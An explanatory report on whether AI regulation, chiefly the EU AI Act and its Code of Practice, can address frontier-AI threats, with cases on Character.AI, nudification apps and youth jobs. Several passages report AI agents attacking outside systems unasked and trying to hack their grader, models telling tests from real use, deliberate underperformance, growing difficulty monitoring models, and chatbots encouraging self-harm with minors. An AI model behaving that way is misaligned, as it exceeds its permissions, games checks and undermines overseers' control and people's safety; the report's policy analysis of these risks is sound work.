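# Can current AI regulation address the major threats from advanced AI, and can development be stopped?

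## The threats, the rules and three kinds of stopping

AI regulation consists of the laws, agreements and company policies that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments have passed a fast-growing number of laws aimed at advanced AI. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems.

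In 2026 the debate widened from how to regulate AI to whether to slow its development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably. This section considers whether existing rules can deal with the gravest harms advanced AI might cause and, if they cannot, whether anyone could stop or slow the technology.

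### How companies build and hold a model

The systems at issue are general-purpose models, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. Developers train them in two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the frontier models of 2023 are ordinary today.

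Lawmakers must specify which models a rule covers, but capability is hard to measure. They often use *training compute* instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A *compute threshold* is an amount above which a legal duty applies, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, which is an advantage for rules meant to apply early.

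However, compute tracks ability less closely than it once did. The evidence comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report found that gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. It also describes distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and acquires much of its skill using relatively little compute.

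A developer decides who may use its model. *Internal deployment* is the company's own use of the model, whether before public release or without any release at all, and outsiders see little of it. The independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

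A developer that releases a model can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse and withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the parameters, creating an *open-weight model* that anyone can download and run. Researchers and smaller firms benefit a good deal from open-weight models, but nobody can recall one after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

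### The threats, by how harm arises

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use means using AI to cause harm deliberately, most seriously through biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues add that nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still holds attackers back. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that acts with little human oversight, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations.

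Malfunctions range from invented facts to *loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence stops in December 2025 and the judgement is now out of date. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company, Anthropic, but he concedes that similar, milder incidents have happened there too.

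He also worries about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human work. If each generation of models speeds up the next, the people checking them have less and less time.

Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, even where every system works as intended. The clearest example is AI's effect on jobs. By the end of 2025, researchers had found no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Bengio and colleagues place manipulation under malicious use, since somebody usually directs it. But its greater harm is to public debate as a whole, so it also belongs among the systemic risks. Their scheme has no separate category for concentrated power. Curl and Rozenshtein treat it together with automation, which could give a few private actors much of the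 wealth and power.

These differences affect which laws can help. A cyberattack has a culprit to prosecute, and often a company that could have refused the culprit's request. Loss of control could begin on a developer's own computers before any customer uses the model, so a rule that applies only from the point of sale would come too late. When a firm replaces its junior staff with software, there may be no wrongdoer and no defect, so safety testing would not help, but tax, labour or competition law might.

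### Laws, promises and lawsuits

Binding law lets a public authority compel a company to act and punish it for refusing. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. A voluntary commitment depends on the company's willingness to keep it and the embarrassment of breaking it. Most frontier risk is still managed through voluntary commitments. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated *safety frameworks*, written policies that describe which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

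A newer example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that companies are asked in the one-page text to have four layers of checks on their own work, including outside evaluators and an independent supervisory board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a court could not enforce it.

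Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow. Still, companies can take voluntary steps faster than most legislatures can act. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and by November the company had begun working with them. Such promises can also become law later, and a few jurisdictions have begun turning company practices into legal duties.

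Under liability law, an injured person sues after the harm has happened, and a court decides who pays. The prospect of paying may make a company careful beforehand, and the legislature need not foresee exactly what will go wrong. But a lawsuit needs a victim who can prove what caused the harm and a defendant with enough money to pay for it. Liability may work for a faulty product, but it offers very little for an engineered pandemic, because no company could compensate the victims.

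Deciding whether to act before or after harm occurs is hard partly because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits until harm provides proof may leave people exposed to that harm.

### Five questions for any rule

Curl and Rozenshtein recommend that policymakers identify the harm first and then the actor best placed to prevent it, before considering timing, enforcement and side effects. For threats from frontier models, this advice amounts to five questions.

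1. Does the rule cover this developer and this model? A compute threshold may miss a distilled model that is small but capable. A rule for companies that sell AI may miss one that only uses it in-house.

2. Does it apply before harm occurs, including inside the company? A duty that begins at public release does not touch internal deployment, however long that lasts.

3. Does it require something that lowers the risk? Publishing a safety framework informs the public, but the danger falls only if the company then tests, guards or withholds its models. Testing has limits of its own, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

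4. Can someone enforce it? An authority needs legal power, skilled staff and access to the facts. A heavy fine deters little if the company expects never to be caught. In the United States there is also *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law, which can remove a rule that was otherwise enforceable.

5. Does it still work if the actor is abroad? A country can regulate the companies on its territory and, to some extent, those that sell there. It has little hold over a foreign group running an open-weight model on its own machines.

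The White House accord does reasonably well on the second question because it concerns controls inside companies. It does badly on the fourth, and it is limited on the fifth because it applies only to six American signatories.

### What "stopping AI" can mean

A government, school or employer can stop people from using AI, either altogether or for one purpose, but the developer keeps the model and goes on building the next one. Such a ban can end a particular harm, such as fake nude images made with an app, but it does not protect against a system that escapes from a laboratory.

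Stopping the release of a model means holding back a finished system. The public cannot misuse the new model, and older products keep running. However, the developer still has the model, and unless the order also covers internal deployment, its staff can use the model to help develop a successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei therefore proposed that government be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

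Stopping the training of stronger models leaves today's systems in use and prevents more capable ones. It addresses loss of control most directly but is also the hardest to arrange, because a rival that keeps training gains ground. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement to stop would also need *verification*, ways for each party to check that the other is keeping it.

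Much confusion comes from applying an objection to the wrong kind of stopping. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the end of 2025, which is a serious argument against a general ban on use but a poor one against halting training, since those people would keep the tools they have. A ban on using existing open-weight models would be hard to enforce because released copies can't be recalled, but that difficulty doesn't apply to models that haven't been trained. The fear that China would pull ahead is a strong argument against an American halt to training, but it hardly matters to whether chatbots should be kept out of primary schools. The objection that delay will lead to deaths, because AI may help to cure diseases, applies both to withholding a useful model and to not building a better one, though the loss is less certain in the second case.

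Supporters of stopping can make the same mistake. Delaying a training run, for example, is a much smaller step than halting research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from a simulation of AI progress used by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. These figures depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and Lifland says they are highly uncertain.

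### Pausing and pacing

A *pause* temporarily halts the training of more capable models. *Pacing* limits how fast capabilities improve without stopping the improvement. Amodei favours pacing and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be developed safely.

According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested a version of pacing in which companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. But pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns in post-training,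 so a company could respect the limit and still produce a more capable system.

In practice the two ideas can run together. If the milestone never arrives, a company that keeps its promise has paused.

Lifland wants to pause all AI research and development, not only training, as soon as possible. This would buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. He and Amodei agree on risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but differ on how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks that spending even an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks the work would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that a slowdown in one country would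 therefore probably not be enough.

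## Chatbots and minors, fake nude images and lost jobs: how far ordinary law reaches

Some harms from AI have already happened, and they show what existing law can do. Families have sued a chatbot company over the deaths of their children, and the European Union has banned software that makes fake nude images. Young people may also be losing entry-level jobs to AI, but the law has done almost nothing about that.

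### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters that they or other users have created. Former Google researchers founded the company behind it in 2021. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI has faced allegations that its chatbots encouraged sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm with minors.

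The best-known suit is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia filed it in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking with the company's chatbots. Garcia had no law on AI companions to rely on, so her lawyers used older laws. Product liability law holds sellers responsible for injuries their defective products cause, and the lawyers argued that the app's design was unsafe for children and that the company had failed to warn of the danger. They also alleged negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders.

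The company replied that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction is useful to later plaintiffs because a court can judge a missing age check without deciding what a chatbot may say. But this was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it.

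In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the company was responsible for the deaths.

By then Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It made the change later in 2025, after 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, sent chatbot companies a letter in August warning about harm to children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The lawsuits and the pressure from regulators probably both contributed, but the change came more than a year and a half after Setzer's death and applied to only one company.

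### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

The lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays Koebler's figures from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue from all sources had peaked at $5.3 million a month. Computing alone therefore cost more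 than the company earned in its best month.

Bankruptcy makes it harder for anyone still suing to collect. A filing normally freezes private lawsuits, and people with injury claims are usually paid after lenders who hold collateral. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In early December it still faced private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators, The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

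The sale also created a new risk, because the assets included users' private conversations. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale. The company then drew up a 48-page contract form for bidders that contained none of the attorneys general's nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. One bidder, formed the day before it bid, had agreed to a $10 million deal that placed no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

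Forty-two attorneys general formally objected on November 23, for reasons given in the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The data came from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had discussed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The company had told users that it would not sell their personal information, but the proposed terms would let a buyer resell it and ignore requests to delete it.

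The auction ended with a better result for children. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai promised that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. It gave no reason, but the states may well have influenced the promise, which came nine days after their objection. Adults' chats will move with the platform, and the buyer has said it will maintain existing privacy standards. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

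### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph into a realistic fake nude. The problem became politically urgent around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. The European Commission had already proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, in November 2025. The proposal did not ban such tools, but the European Parliament and national governments added a ban during negotiations.

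The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the ban began to apply on December 2. The EU had a binding prohibition less than a year after the Grok scandal, which is very quick for the EU. The original AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. The ban moved faster partly because lawmakers could attach it to a bill already under way.

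The AI Act's new ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

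The ban also affects systems that weren't built for nudification. Providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A general image generator can therefore stay on sale if its maker takes sufficient steps to prevent people from using it to make fake nudes.

US law mostly targets the images themselves. Nearly all states prohibit fake intimate images made without consent, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them once notified. By then other people may have copied the image. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president, argued that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

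Consent also gives lawmakers a fairly clear line to draw. Election deepfakes are harder to regulate, because a law against misleading images can also cover parody and satire. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked such laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds.

Enforcement is the weak point of the EU ban. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but an operator with no staff or money in Europe has little reason to fear them. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That count dates from the ban's first days, so it doesn't show how well the ban will work after a year.

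The European Commission is therefore also pressing the companies through which people find the apps. On the first day it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lets it do this, and all of these companies have large businesses in Europe. The pressure could make the apps much harder to find, but it won't stop someone who runs an open-weight image model on a home computer.

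### Young workers and jobs that never appear

Researchers disagree about how much AI has harmed young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University looked at US workers aged 22 to 25. They found that employment in the jobs whose tasks AI can most readily do was 19% below that of the workers' peers. The gap is relative, so some of it could come from growth elsewhere, and it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of those jobs.

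Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). The bank found no discernible fall in total headcount.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general cause such as a weaker economy.

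These results conflict less than they appear to, because employers can hire fewer beginners for some time before total employment falls, and AI can affect one country's labour market sooner than another's. The American and French studies are decent evidence that young people in exposed occupations are doing worse than others. The Canadian result is a good reason not to blame AI for the whole decline in youth hiring.

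Hardly any AI law deals with job losses. Curl and Rozenshtein give one example of a law aimed at AI's economic effects, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which extends performers' rights over their voices to AI-generated copies. They thought broader legislation was unlikely in the near future, partly because many states had only recently set up groups to study these effects. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, but an employer that stops hiring junior workers of every background does not discriminate. The EU's AI Act will require employers to tell workers when they are subject to certain high-risk systems, but not to keep, retrain or compensate workers those systems replace.

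General employment law does slightly more. US federal law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whatever the reason, and New York asks employers on its notice form whether automation played a part. But these rules don't prevent layoffs, and they don't apply when a company simply stops advertising junior posts, which is the change the French data suggest.

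A lawsuit would be no more useful. A graduate who never gets an interview can't know whether the vacancy disappeared because of software, high interest rates or a cautious manager. Even with proof that software was the cause, the graduate would usually have no claim, because companies can legally use machines to save labour.

### What makes a harm easy to regulate

The five questions from the previous section give quite different answers for the three harms.

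| Question | Suits against Character.AI | EU nudification ban | Law on job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover this developer and model? | Yes, if the court accepts that the app is a product | Yes, whatever the model's size | Only in narrow cases, such as copied voices |
| Does it apply before harm? | No, though fear of a suit may make companies careful | Yes | Only as notice of a mass layoff |
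| Does it require something that lowers the risk? | Not directly; the company restricted minors under pressure | Yes, adequate safeguards | No |
| Can someone enforce it? | Yes, while the defendant can pay | Yes, but popular sites remained online at first | Yes for notices; there is no duty to hire |
| Does it work if the actor is abroad? | Poorly, unless the company has US assets | Partly, through app stores and search engines | No |

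Liability worked for the Garcia family because there was an identifiable victim, a known company and a second defendant, Google, that could easily afford a settlement. Courts also have long experience of awarding damages to families for a child's death. The nudification ban had different advantages, since lawmakers could describe the harmful output precisely and society loses almost nothing without it. Job loss has none of these features, because the victims are hard to identify and the same software may benefit customers and other workers.

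A catastrophe caused by AI would have some of the things ordinary law needs. If a system escaped from a company's computers, investigators could probably identify the developer. They might not be able to after an attack with an engineered virus, especially if the attacker had used an open-weight model on private machines. There would certainly be victims, but in the worst case no working court would be left to hear their claims.

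Even a known and wealthy developer would have too little to lose. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it reason to spend on prevention only a twentieth of what the danger would justify. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Character.AI had a small-scale version of it, since the two winning bids totaled little more than $52 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the largest losses.

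The EU ban is a better template for catastrophic risk because it applies before anyone is harmed. Lawmakers can't prohibit a frontier model as easily as a nudification app, since the ability to find software flaws helps owners as well as attackers. But they could copy the duty to have adequate safeguards before release. An inspector can check an image generator's safeguards fairly simply by trying to make the forbidden pictures. There is no comparably simple check for loss of control, and the duty would have to begin before internal deployment rather than at release.

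## The European Union's AI Act

The ban on nudification apps is a recent addition to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and whose duties have begun in stages since then. Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI. It prohibits a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Because a frontier model has no single use, lawmakers added separate rules for the models themselves. These are the rules relevant to biological attacks and loss of control.

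### Duties for all models and for the largest

The Act calls these systems general-purpose AI models. Every company that offers one in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The company must also inform the firms that build products on the model. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to write the documentation unless their model poses "systemic risk". These duties help customers and copyright holders but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

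Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale harm arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. This covers biological weapons and loss of control as well as wider damage to society. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The developer may then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

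Compute is an imperfect guide to danger, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can vote by simple majority to send the Commission an alert about a model, which can lead to designation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Such an alert could catch a small but capable distilled model if somebody notices what it can do.

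Article 55 of the Act gives the developer of a systemic-risk model four further duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would
- to assess and reduce its systemic risks
- to report serious incidents
- to protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. A separate document, the Code of Practice, supplies most of the detail.

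### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof, and companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

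A signatory starts by writing a safety framework and giving an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the framework, the company estimates when it will build a model more dangerous than any it already has.

The company then identifies the risks of each model. Four are compulsory:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
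- loss of control
- enabling large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also consider other risks to health, safety, rights and society. The Code mentions concentration of power and threats to economic security as examples, but leaves the company to judge whether its model poses them.

For each risk, the company works out how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The tests must bring out the model's full ability and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. To see that full ability, testers also need a version with few or no safeguards. Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

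Next the company uses its own standard to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It divides each compulsory risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and explains which safeguards would make each tier acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for errors in testing. If the risk is still too high, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

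European rules for large aircraft are stricter, tolerating a catastrophic failure only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour. The Code sets no such number, partly because nobody can calculate the equivalent probability for an AI model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making companies fix their tiers beforehand, since they can't relax them when a release is near. This is only partly true, because a company can revise its framework if it records the change and the reasons. How firm the commitment is therefore depends on the AI Office's willingness to object.

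The safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The company's security must at least withstand a group equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million. That describes a serious criminal operation, but a major state could mount a far stronger attack. The company has to prepare for a state attack only if it expects one.

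By the time of release, the company gives the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. If something goes wrong later, the company has two days to file a first incident report for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

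### Models still inside the company

The Code partly covers internal deployment. Its definition of "use" includes the company's own use, and signatories promise to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, such as whenever training passes a set amount of compute. But the main safeguards come at release. The company must complete a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and the AI Office normally sees the results only then. With the Office's consent, the company can submit the full report up to 15 working days later.

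A company could therefore spend six months using a new model to build its successor before the AI Office received a full account of the new model's dangers. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop other models and what it plans for the next six months. This is useful information about recursive self-improvement, but it may arrive after the successor is running.

The Act itself may be even weaker than the Code. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers therefore argue the Commission cannot act on what happens in a company's tests. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. The Commission has a reasonable case for acting on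 tests if the company has since released the model, but a much weaker one if the model never leaves the laboratory.

### Armies and intelligence services

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which were reluctant to give up that power.

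The Act exempts only AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a police force that borrows an army's surveillance system for ordinary crime must follow the Act. A company that sells a model to the public also keeps its duties for that model even if an army is a customer. But an intelligence agency could use AI to watch a whole population, or an army could automate work that once needed thousands of willing soldiers, without breaking the Act. National constitutions and human rights law would still apply, and courts could enforce them afterwards, but they don't require anyone to test the system beforehand.

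The Act does little to prevent AI from concentrating power in governments. Companies must consider concentration of power as a possible risk, but the Act exempts the institutions best able to seize power with AI when they act in the name of security. The Code also lets companies redact their reports to the AI Office where national-security law requires it. If the US government classified information about a model, an American developer could have to withhold that information from the AI Office.

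### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the model rules through the AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also withdraw a model from the EU market, as the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) notes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is less than half the maximum for selling a nudification app.

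The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that these powers also apply to companies based abroad, and that refusing to supply information is itself punishable. Before August, the Commission had to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to the privacy association IAPP, it pressed Anthropic earlier in the year for access to its Mythos model, and the company declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

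The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commission vice-president Virkkunen said some developers didn't receive a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, Nemko Digital reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

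The harder test is the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and similar incidents at Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

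By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or ordered any model off the market. Four months is short for an EU investigation, but AI companies can release several models in that time.

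Few people are available to do this work. The unit with the new powers had 36 staff in July, according to The Next Web, and Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety. The Commission is expanding the office, according to Fortune (2026), and can consult the Scientific Panel. But 40 people have to examine the work of several companies that each employ thousands, and the hardest questions need specialists whom those companies also want to hire. On October 9 Virkkunen nevertheless called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The wording of the rules may be adequate if the Commission wins the argument about research, but the office probably has too few staff to apply them.

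### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus, which introduced the nudification ban, mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices have moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready.

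The delay affects ordinary people more than it affects frontier developers. Until December 2027, for example, banks and public bodies won't have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. Employers also have longer before they must tell workers about such systems. Data-protection and discrimination laws still apply, but the person harmed mostly has to discover the problem and complain.

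The Omnibus left the model rules in force and kept the AI Office's power to enforce them from August 2026. It also kept the older prohibitions, including those on social scoring and harmful manipulation. The part of the AI Act that deals with catastrophic risk has therefore not been postponed, although some critics describe the whole Act as postponed.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

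Suppose an American company that has signed the Code trains a model with 10^26 operations and plans to sell access through its own servers. It notifies the Commission when it learns that training will pass 10^25 operations, and it tests the model at intervals.

One of these tests suggests that the model can correct the mistakes of a person with no laboratory training who is trying to grow a dangerous virus. The company then runs an uplift study, which compares novices who get help from the model with novices who have only ordinary internet searches. Those with the model's help do much better. Under the company's framework, the model has reached a tier that requires strong safeguards.

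The company could abandon the model, but the Code doesn't require it to. It removes some virology papers from the training data, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens conversations and gives full access only to vetted biologists. It then hires outsiders to try to break these defences. If they mostly fail, the company can declare the risk acceptable and release the model on the day it sends its report to Brussels, without waiting for approval.

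If the AI Office disagrees, it has to gather evidence and order a change while customers are already using the model. The order could still be very effective, because the company controls every copy and can add a filter or close the service within hours. But a terrorist who had already obtained the instructions would keep them. If an attack followed, the ten-day deadline for reporting deaths wouldn't start until the company learned that its model was involved, which might never happen if the outbreak looked natural.

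The Act also covers a developer outside Europe that builds a model with the same ability and publishes its parameters for free, if the developer makes the model available in the EU. Open-source developers get no exemption from the systemic-risk duties. The foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU.

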